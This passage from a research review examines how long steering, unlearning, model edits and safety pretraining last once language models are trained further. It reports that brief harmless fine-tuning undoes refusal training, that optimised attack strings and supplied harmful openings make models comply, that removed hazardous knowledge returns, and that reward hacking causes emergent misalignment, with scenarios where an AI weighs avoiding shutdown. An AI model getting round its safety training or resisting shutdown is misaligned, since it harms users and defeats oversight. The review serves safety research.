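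Adapters also work where no prompt can produce the trait. In another task, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model couldn't use on request. Prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher, but with adapters the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher. Over all nine tasks, adapters gave a better average trade-off than preventative steering and prompting, but the confidence intervals are wide.

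Hidden triggers complicate the results for preventative steering as well. When Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation, the steered model's evil score dropped from 33.3 to 4.8. The change improved the score here, but it means the score after steering depends partly on how closely the test resembles the training.

Inoculation prompting also has the clearest report from a production setting. Riché and colleagues cite MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), who found that it cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. However, inoculation prompting changes the prompt rather than a feature. The feature-based experiments here used open models, and some followed a realistic open training recipe.

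### Side effects on refusal

Whatever steering leaves in the weights can include changes that nobody intended. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three chat models on data that teach hallucination or sycophancy, steered towards the same trait during training, and measured refusal after removing the vector. For hallucination, the side effect was larger than the intended one:

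| Model | Hallucination score after steering at strength 3 | Successful harmful requests, no steering | Successful harmful requests, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6 | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3 | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0 | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering barely affected coherence or general knowledge, so the usual checks would have missed its effect on refusal. The change is welcome, but it may not be an improvement over the original models, because the hallucination data seem to weaken refusal on their own and steering may mostly have prevented that.

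Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, but compliance with unsafe requests fell slightly on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so differences this small could be noise.

### When the interventions started and ended

The main experiments in these studies vary the type and strength of the intervention far more than its timing:

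| Study | Kind of training | When the intervention was active | Training after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | Supervised, 439 updates | Throughout, in a fresh model or after 100–439 updates of learning the trait | None |
| Riché and colleagues | Supervised, one pass through the data in the French example | Throughout | None |
| Tang and colleagues | Supervised | Throughout | None |
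| *Anatomy of Post-Training* | Mainly preference training | Throughout | None |
| Fel and colleagues, sycophancy | Preference training | Throughout | None |
| Fel and colleagues, Countdown | Reinforcement learning, at least 150 updates | Throughout | None |

None of these experiments steers during only the first or only the last part of a fine-tuning run. The comparison would take little compute, since one of Grant and colleagues' runs takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. But it would have to account for the learning rate, which in their runs falls linearly after a short warm-up. The second half therefore contains only about a quarter of the summed learning rate, and a vector applied there would have much less opportunity to change the weights. The forked design described earlier would avoid this problem.

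The studies also don't compare supervised and preference training while holding the trait and the data fixed. Inoculation prompting worked well against malice in supervised training and poorly against sycophancy in preference training, but the malicious data showed the trait openly, while the preference data hardly showed it. The kind of training that follows an edit may also matter. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote an ablation of refusal into the weights of finished models. The ablation lost 69% of its effect under their supervised fine-tuning and 2% under their reinforcement learning from human feedback.

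## Tests that continue training after the edit

Many other experiments use the same design as Glass and colleagues, though few involve interpretability. Researchers change a model at or near the end of training, resume training for another purpose, and measure how much of the change remains.

### Safety training under harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. They trained two chat models for one pass through harmless instruction data, then tested them with 330 harmful requests. A judge model scored the answers. With one dataset, Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. More passes through the data did not necessarily weaken safety further, perhaps because overfitted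 models are also worse at answering harmful requests.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found larger losses after much less training, though with more aggressive settings. They fine-tuned two newer models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They tested each model as released and also after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests:

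| Model | Extra safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | About 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

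The harmless fine-tuning repeated 100 examples five times, which took only 25 updates, while the larger round of safety training took about 2,500. If the learning-rate schedules had the same shape, the fine-tuning's summed learning rate was about a fortieth of that of the safety training it undid. Making an edit at the very end of a developer's training therefore does little to protect it once a customer fine-tunes the model.

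The loss was smaller with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Unsafe answers stayed between 0.1% and 24.5% after 100 examples but rose to between 9% and 59% after 5,000.

These results complicate the data hypothesis. The later data contain no harmful requests, so training on them doesn't directly reward answering such requests, though it does reward answering whatever the user asks. Guo and colleagues tested whether a few unusual examples were responsible by selecting the 100 whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The Llama models still gave unsafe answers more than 52% of the time, compared with 63–83% for random examples.

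They argue that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 after the longer one. Starting each answer with an apology, without any training, cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The network computes its output almost directly from those activations, so the copy would transfer nearly any difference between two models, wherever it arose.

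The group also reports that other skills taught by late fine-tuning survived better than safety. But in three of their four comparisons, the late training had improved the skill by at most two points or made it worse, so there was little or no gain to lose. In the fourth, Qwen's score on questions about news articles rose from 32.1 to 39.4, then dropped to 37.9 after the 100 Alpaca examples, losing about a fifth of the gain.

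A short test can also miss a failure that comes later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier findings that models can stay safe for several steps of fine-tuning and then fail quickly.

### Edits to single facts

Model editing rewrites selected weights to replace one fact with another, such as changing an actress's native language from French to English. Several methods first locate the layers that hold the fact, so they closely resemble interpretability-guided edits.

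*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits made with two of the editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning questions.

| Editing method | Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
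|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-J 6B | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J 6B | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Full fine-tuning removed less than 1% of the editing success in GPT-J but 74–80% of it in Llama 2. LoRA, which protected safety training, damaged the edits in GPT-J more than full fine-tuning did. The researchers suggest that GPT-J is more robust because its feed-forward layers are larger, but the sizes they compare differ by only 14%.

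Edits to common words such as "English" or "piano" tended to survive fine-tuning, while edits to rare ones such as "Lecanorales" tended to disappear. The lost edits had also changed the model's activations less. When an edit disappeared, the original fact often didn't come back. In one example, the researchers changed an employee's city from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model's answer was London. Fine-tuning moved the activations further than editing had, in a nearly unrelated direction, so it seems to have overwritten these edits incidentally rather than reversed them.

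Freezing the edited layers didn't protect the edits either. In one comparison with 100 edits, 98% worked after fine-tuning the whole network, but only 72% after fine-tuning just the unedited layers. Cheng and colleagues explain that when fewer layers can change, each one changes more, which disrupts the coordination between layers that an edit depends on.

Judging whether late edits are unusually fragile requires comparing them with facts learned in pretraining under the same fine-tuning. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) makes this comparison using fine-tuning data unrelated to the edits. Fine-tuning can damage both kinds of knowledge, and the amount of damage depends on the fine-tuning task and, for edited facts, on the editing method.

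### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge, for example about biological weapons, from a trained model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of historical events, and split them into five sets of 157. They applied an unlearning method to Llama 3 8B for all five sets, then retrained the model on four of them for up to six passes and tested it on the fifth.

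For facts from pretraining, models edited with any of the three unlearning methods regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. The retraining had not taught the models those facts, so the information must still have been in the weights.

The result was different for the random birth years of made-up people, which the model had learned in an extra round of fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, less than 35% of the accuracy returned. Guessing among the four possible answers would give about 25%, so little or none of the knowledge had come back.

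The unlearning came at the end of training in both cases, but the model had learned the historical events early and the random birthdays late. The historical events were harder to remove, which fits the foundation hypothesis. However, the two kinds of fact differ in more than timing, since real events appear in many contexts in pretraining data. Facts learned late aren't always easy to remove, either. When Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into the first half of the layers and unlearned them using only the second half, accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

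Knowledge may return partly because unlearning adds something to the network that hides the knowledge instead of removing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to suppress the display of knowledge that is still in the network. Later training can then bring the knowledge back just by disrupting the suppression. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that learn logical clauses. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses brought back an erased one, and nearly all of the later weight change was parallel to the change that had erased it. After the factual edits, by contrast, fine-tuning changed the weights in a new direction.

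*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such recovery. Training on related text can move the weights much as training on the removed material would, even if the text contains none of that material. The analysis covers only knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that later training can reteach the removed material, even with data that developers meant the model to keep. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) therefore compares an unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the material, which ideally shouldn't recover anything. In a similar check by Deeb and Roger, a model that had never seen the random birthdays reached only 31.2% after the same retraining.

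### Ablation in the weights, and self-repair

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* tested a much cruder edit. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise names in text. They then zeroed the weights of the half of its neurons most strongly associated with place names. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the same data, it had recovered to 0.915, and the concept of a place name had shifted towards earlier layers.

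The choice of neurons is questionable in another model, DistilGPT2, because removing random neurons lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.219, while removing the place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. Even a well-chosen set may soon become outdated. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* that the neurons linked to a concept in image generators change at every step of fine-tuning.

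A network can also make up for an ablation without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and could plausibly have prepared it for such damage.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this self-repair for single attention heads in Pythia 1B, over a million tokens of text. It compared the drop in a head's own contribution to the correct next token's score with the drop in the score itself. If the head's contribution drops by 2 but the score drops by only 0.5, other components must have made up the other 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete.

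Self-repair happens within one forward pass (a single run of the network on an input), leaves the weights unchanged, and stops when the ablation ends. Relearning changes the weights over many updates, and its effects can remain afterward. Researchers can separate the two by testing the network after the edit but before any further training. DistilBERT scored 0.034 at that point, so self-repair did very little and almost all of the later recovery was relearning.

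If other components immediately compensate for an ablated feature, the loss rises less, so the gradient to rebuild the feature is weaker. The ablation could then look stable during further training because it never removed much of the behaviour.

### Elasticity

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for why safety training is fragile, including that it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, or that it depends on a small share of the weights. Elasticity is the proposal most relevant to timing. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that further training pulls a model back towards its pretraining behaviour because the model saw far more pretraining data than safety data.

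Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, and the expected length of the code is

L = E[Σₖ −log₂ p(xₖ | x₀, …, xₖ₋₁)]

which is the usual training loss measured in bits. Training on several datasets therefore amounts to compressing them together. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the safety data and D₃ a small amount of later fine-tuning data, with |Dᵢ| for the size of each. The best joint code uses a weighted average of their probabilities:

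p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

A large dataset has more influence on this average, so the model favours it when it can't compress everything equally well. If γ₁ and γ₂ are normalised compression rates for the pretraining and safety data, the main theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with l = |D₃|/|D₂| and k = |D₁|/|D₂|

where l is much smaller than 1, k is much larger than 1, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are 100,000 times as large as the safety data, a little fine-tuning changes the compression of the safety data roughly 100,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the softer one, which stands for the smaller dataset, stretches further.

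They tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model back towards pretraining is easier than moving it away. They saved three checkpoints during one pass of fine-tuning and collected answers from each. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers, and the reverse. The reverse, which moves the model back towards pretraining, gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). A lower loss could also mean that earlier checkpoints write more predictable text, which would make their answers easier to learn from any starting point.

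The second prediction, rebound, is that a more strongly aligned model reverts faster. The group trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on a larger number of safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews.

Part of this result can be explained without any pull back toward pretraining. If each update closes a tenth of the gap between a model and its new data, a model that starts further away will move faster at first. But this wouldn't make the model that started safest end up the least safe, so that reversal is better evidence for rebound.

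Rebound is hard to reconcile with the spring analogy, however, in which more safety data should make the second spring stiffer and the fall slower. Consistent with the analogy, Guo and colleagues found that models with 10,000 extra safety examples usually held up better than those with 256. Their later data were harmless, while Ji and colleagues used data that directly opposed the safety training, so rebound may not occur when customers fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes.

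The theorem's normalised rate is a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher value should mean better compression, yet in the argument it means worse compression. The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so it would predict the same result in any order, including with the safety data first. As an account of timing, it is a version of the data hypothesis in which only the amounts of data matter. Amounts alone can't explain why the ablation that Glass and colleagues tested lost most of its effect under one kind of later training and almost none under another, or why the model that had learned "Philadelphia" output "London" instead of returning to "Paris".

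One of the group's experiments does vary timing. They took checkpoints of a small model, TinyLlama, after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining, and gave each the same safe training followed by the same unsafe training. Later checkpoints initially lost their safety faster. The design is close to the forked one described earlier, since every fork got the same edit and the same training after it, and the result favours earlier edits. But the experiment covers only the last third of those 3 trillion tokens, and no fork returned to pretraining after the edit. The checkpoints may have differed in learning rate as well as in how much the model had learned.

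### Distillation into a fresh network

Most of the other tests don't compare a late edit with a matched early one, so they show how much of a late change survives but not whether the same change would have survived better if made earlier. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by comparing unlearned models with models trained from the start on filtered data.

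The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. To make the first model forget Korean, they trained it to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They treated this as an ideal form of unlearning. They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the same outputs.

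All three models now behaved alike. But when they were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the model that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the fresh network learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same for arithmetic, where the aim was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Since the models' outputs matched before the test, the difference must come from what the first model's weights still held.

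Developers who need unlearning won't usually have a filtered model to imitate, so the researchers applied ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model. They then distilled the result by training a new network to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. The new network relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as slowly as the model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the initial unlearning was poor. In arithmetic, one method left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills it should have kept and 6.8% on those it should have lost, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method.

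A full restart is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned network only partly before distillation:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

θ stands for the unlearned weights, N for random noise and β for the scale of the noise. With α = 0, the network keeps its old weights, and with α = β = 1, it starts from scratch. Removing more of the old weights made the unlearning more durable and the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as training on filtered data and took 60–80% of the compute.

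Distillation turns a late edit into something like an early one. The unlearning happens after the first model has finished training, but the new network trains on the edited model's outputs from its first update and never acquires the old mechanism. That supports intervening early to stop a network from learning something. It doesn't show that an early edit lasts once researchers lift it, because neither the new network nor the English-only model was trained on Korean between the edit and the test.

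The results were less clear on a realistic task. The researchers used the partial method to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from Gemma 2 2B. This slowed relearning in every setting they tried, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. They think the repair was too short because it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

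## Pretraining runs that vary when safety data is introduced

Sam and colleagues ran the most direct test of timing in language-model pretraining, although they changed the training data, not the model's features. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. They then gave every model the same post-training.

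Each model trained only on text rated as safe until the safety data was introduced. The "never" model therefore trained on filtered text throughout, unlike an ordinary model. The other models were first trained on harmful subjects, in any form, when the intervention started, so the runs vary the timing of both.

### The safety data

The data come from an earlier project by many of the same researchers, which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and used the harmful ones in three ways:

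- A language model rewrote moderately harmful pages to keep the facts but explain the dangers. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
- The most harmful pages became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into educational articles on ethics.
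- In harmful text, they inserted a special warning token at random, at about 5% of positions. Safe text never contained it.

The warning token can be used to generate text more safely. Language models usually generate text by sampling each token from the most likely candidates, and Sam and colleagues used the top ten. Their alternative, SafeBeam, develops ten continuations in parallel. At each step it extends them, checks the probability the model gives the warning token of coming next, and discards the half of the candidates where that probability is highest. It then keeps the ten most probable of the rest. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly would give the token a probability of about 5% in harmful text and almost zero elsewhere, so SafeBeam depends on a fairly small signal.

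### Results before and after fine-tuning

The researchers tested the models at three stages. Right after pretraining, they gave the models the beginnings of harmful texts to continue. After instruction tuning, which included some safety examples, they gave the models harmful requests from four standard benchmarks. They repeated these requests after training the models for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate test, an algorithm searched for a string of tokens that would make each model start its answer to a harmful request with "Sure".

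| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack strings | little difference | 20% or 60% |

The models differed most clearly after training on GSM8K, which matters most here because it is the only one of these tests that adds training unrelated to safety. Introducing safety data early worked well on this test, but with ordinary sampling the earliest start was not the best.

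The first version of the paper, from January 2026, concluded that earlier interventions generally make models more robust. A February revision concluded that the best time depends on the setting. The second conclusion fits the table better, and the January results already suggested it.

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The error bars for ordinary sampling come from generating answers five times with each model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between repeated pretraining runs. A run took six to seven days on 32 high-end graphics processors, which makes repetition expensive.

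The model that never received safety data was the least safe straight after pretraining. Maini and colleagues had similarly found that, after training on GSM8K, a model pretrained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, against 38.8% for one pretrained on unfiltered pages. They think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The "never" run is therefore a weak baseline, and beating it is little evidence about the effect of timing. Comparing the runs that introduced safety data 0%, 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining is more informative.

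Introducing safety data early did not make the models refuse harmless requests more often under ordinary sampling. Under SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

### Why the best start depends on how the model generates text

SafeBeam works only if the model can predict the warning token well, and a model that starts at 0% has had the longest to learn where that token appears. Linear probes support this explanation. Sam and colleagues trained them on last-token activations from 500 safe and 500 harmful web texts, and the probes separated the two groups best in models with the earliest start. The effect was slight without warning tokens and clearer with them, and it was weaker in the first and middle layers than in the last.

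Ordinary sampling doesn't use the model's prediction of the token. A model can represent harmfulness clearly and still write harmful text, just as a probe can read a feature that the network doesn't use. That would explain why the model with the best-separated representations was not the safest under ordinary sampling.

It doesn't explain why a start at 20% or 60% was better than one at 0%. The researchers suggest that safety training may last better once a model has trained on a lot of general, safe text. Another possibility is that the tagged pages teach harmful content as well as the warning, and a model that starts at 0% is trained on more of them. SafeBeam can use the warning to avoid the harmful content the model has learned, but ordinary sampling can't. If this were the whole explanation, the advantage of a later start should disappear in the runs without tags, where the researchers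 used only the rewritten pages and refusals.

The attack strings are an exception. SafeBeam resisted them best in the models whose safety data started at 20% or 60%, even though those models presumably predicted the warning token less well. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it.

### Timing or dose?

Starting earlier also means training on more safety data, which the researchers listed as a limitation in the January version. In the revision, they reply that the effect is not monotonic. If the amount of safety data were all that mattered, starting at 0% should always work best, but under ordinary sampling it doesn't.

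That reply rules out the simplest version of the objection only for ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, the earliest start and largest dose usually gave the best result, as a pure dose effect would predict. Even for ordinary sampling, the best dose may be intermediate, with too little safety data teaching the model too little and too much crowding out something useful. A larger dose could also help while an early first exposure to harmful text hurts.

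To separate these, researchers could give every model the same 120 billion tokens of safety training, but in a different fifth of the run. But a model that received it in the first fifth would then train on 480 billion tokens of other data. That would test much more severely whether the change sticks, since no model in the actual runs stopped receiving safety data before pretraining ended.

### Safety data in pretraining or only afterwards

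Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on warning tokens during pretraining with one trained on them only during instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a dataset of math problems, the first complied with about 8% of harmful requests and the second with about 30%. They conclude that safety training added later is brittle.

The gap probably overstates the effect of the tokens' timing. The second model had standard pretraining, but the first may have had the full recipe, which also includes rewritten pages, refusals and articles on ethics, and which gives roughly the same 8%. Those data alone had lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. If the first model had them too, adding warning tokens lowered the rate by about 12 points in pretraining and about 9 in instruction tuning. The pretraining stage also contained far more tagged text.

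Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, made a more complete comparison. After every passage of up to about 100 words, they inserted a short "reflection" that labelled the passage safe or unsafe, and they taught the model to stop writing after an unsafe label. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and tried reflections in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests under attack. In the first attack, the researchers wrote the opening characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The other two used optimised strings on two sets of requests.

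| Stage with reflections | Harmful opening supplied | Optimised strings, DirectHarm4 | Optimised strings, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The second row is the most relevant to timing. Using reflections throughout pretraining cut the rate of harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%, measured straight after pretraining. After ordinary post-training without reflections, the benefit was gone, and on one set of requests the model did much worse than the ordinary model.

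However, the early reflections seem to have made the later ones more effective. Models with reflections in both stages recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for models with reflections only in post-training. The early reflections may have given the models a better sense of what is harmful, which they used only when post-training kept them writing reflections.

To help both kinds of model withstand fine-tuning, the researchers mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into the new data and supplied the first token of a reflection at the start of each answer. With these safeguards, both withstood harmless fine-tuning. Under fine-tuning on harmful answers, the model that had learned reflections only in post-training soon stopped writing them, while the model that had learned them in both stages kept writing them for longer. Without the safeguards, compliance in the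 model with reflections in both stages was 20.8% rather than 0% after harmless fine-tuning, and 79.5% rather than 7.0% after harmful fine-tuning. Developers who offer fine-tuning as a service could add such safeguards, but they couldn't impose them on people who download the weights.

### Leaving material out

Filtering the pretraining data is the simplest way to intervene from the first token. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filters out dangerous knowledge, and the resulting models resisted long fine-tuning intended to teach it. Like the English-only model in the distillation experiments, these models had no old mechanism for fine-tuning to revive. Timing matters because a filter that starts halfway through pretraining can't remove what the model has already learned.

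Filtering works less well when a model can infer the missing material from what remains. Li and colleagues tested this by teaching 135-million-parameter models which drugs cause which effects in an invented medical world. Describing a drug's side effects counted as safe, but naming a drug that would cause a given harm did not. They removed every unsafe statement from pretraining. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of the harmful questions, because it could reverse what it knew about side effects. When they also removed the statements about harmful side effects, the rate fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions dropped from 73% to 54%. Adding reflections to the first filtered dataset cut the rate to 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75%.

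### Throughout pretraining or only near the end

The comparison that best controls for the amount of safety data comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). In *Alignment Pretraining*, they studied whether models behave like the AI systems in their training data. They wrote synthetic documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice, such as whether to avoid being shut down, and takes the aligned option. They then asked models to choose between two actions in thousands of similar situations.

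The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Some received the synthetic documents throughout, others only during midtraining, and others only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end. All then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised and preference training. The table gives the share of choices that were misaligned when the prompt identified the model as an AI. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the original reduction that remained after post-training.

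| When the model saw the documents | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training | Share of the reduction left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 41.0% | – |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% | 81% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% | 54% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% | 61% |

Before post-training, the documents introduced latest had the largest effect, as the recency hypothesis predicts. Post-training then reversed part of the change in every model, but least in the one that had seen the documents throughout. That model had also seen eleven times as many synthetic tokens, so its smaller reversal may not be evidence for the foundation hypothesis. The model with the extra stage came within two percentage points of it with a small fraction of the data. Tice and colleagues conclude that developers can get most of the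 benefit without repeating pretraining.

The last two rows are a better test, because the dose is the same. The learning rate also rose to the same peak and fell to zero in both stages, so its sum over the documents was roughly equal. The later documents had the larger effect, both before and after post-training. This may be due to their concentration as well as their timing, since the documents made up half of the text in the extra stage but only 1% in midtraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that specialised data work better when spread thinly through pretraining than when they dominate individual batches, which would predict a larger effect from midtraining. When the group first removed most AI-related text from the web data, the extra stage again led to fewer misaligned choices than midtraining after post-training (14.5% against 17.5%), but slightly more before it (2.8% against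 2.3%). Each model was also trained only once, so a replication could change the order.

Before post-training, documents about misaligned AI raised the share of misaligned choices to 50.8% when they appeared throughout, 67.2% when they appeared in midtraining and 73.5% when they appeared in the extra stage. After post-training, the two models trained on them late still made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model, at 46.8% and 47.5% against its 41.0%. Surprisingly, the model trained on them throughout made far fewer, at 26.8%.

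This is hard to reconcile with the idea that whatever a model learns early is hardest to change. If that were so, the model with the most bad examples should have ended up worse than the ordinary one, but it ended up better. The group suggests that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The probe results of Sam and colleagues fit this suggestion, since early exposure to labelled harmful text gave their models a clearer internal distinction between harmful and safe. On this view, the representation of a behaviour lasts from early training, but later training largely determines whether the model acts on it.

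Tice and colleagues also continued training on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The models kept roughly the same levels of misalignment they had after post-training, with no sign of the return towards pretraining behaviour that Ji and colleagues describe. But training on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport produced emergent misalignment in all four of the main models, including the one trained on aligned documents throughout, and no pretraining mix consistently gave better protection.

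### Other recent timing studies

Mixing post-training data into pretraining can also protect ordinary skills. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), 135-million-parameter models that saw some of the post-training data during pretraining retained what they learned from it better after a further round of fine-tuning, and this held for four training pipelines. At a given loss on the new task, they had forgotten less of the old one, so the benefit did not come simply from resisting new learning. However, as in the comparison of reflections, these models saw the data both early and late. The experiment therefore shows that adding an early stage helps, but not that an early stage can replace a late one.

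*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) changes only the text in the last window of pretraining. It starts from the idea that models which look alike at the end of pretraining may still respond differently to the same post-training. If so, tests of a base model's behaviour can miss effects of an intervention that appear only after post-training.

### Comparing data with edits to features

Safety data change what the loss rewards, while an ablation leaves it as it was. The two-layer model from the earlier analysis makes the difference concrete. The target there was x_c + x_u, so the best coefficient on the unwanted feature x_u was 1. Suppose that a share p of the examples now has the target x_c instead. The network can't tell the two kinds of example apart, so the best coefficient b minimises

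(1 − p)(b − 1)² + pb²

which gives b = 1 − p. If a fifth of the examples are new, training moves the coefficient from 1 to 0.8 and keeps it there for as long as the mixture stays the same. An ablation that leaves the data alone does not move this target, and training heads back to 1.

If safety data work when they stay in the mixture until pretraining ends, that therefore doesn't suggest that a brief ablation starting at the same point would last. A closer equivalent would be to penalize the feature in the loss until pretraining ends, because that also changes what training rewards. The warning tokens resemble inoculation prompts, since a model can learn to produce harmful text after a warning without learning to produce it in general.

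In the linear model, the timing of new data doesn't affect the final result if training continues for long enough, and neither does the timing of an ablation. Real networks did differ depending on when the data was introduced, so either their training stopped before the differences disappeared or the order of the data led them to different solutions. If the second is right, timing would matter for feature edits too, but these experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

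The fine-tuning tests apply more directly to interpretability-guided interventions. Fine-tuning on GSM8K doesn't reward harmful answers and no longer includes the safety data, so it could undo a change made through data in much the same way as one made by an edit. The experiments with reflections and synthetic documents suggest that an early change is most useful when later training builds on it.

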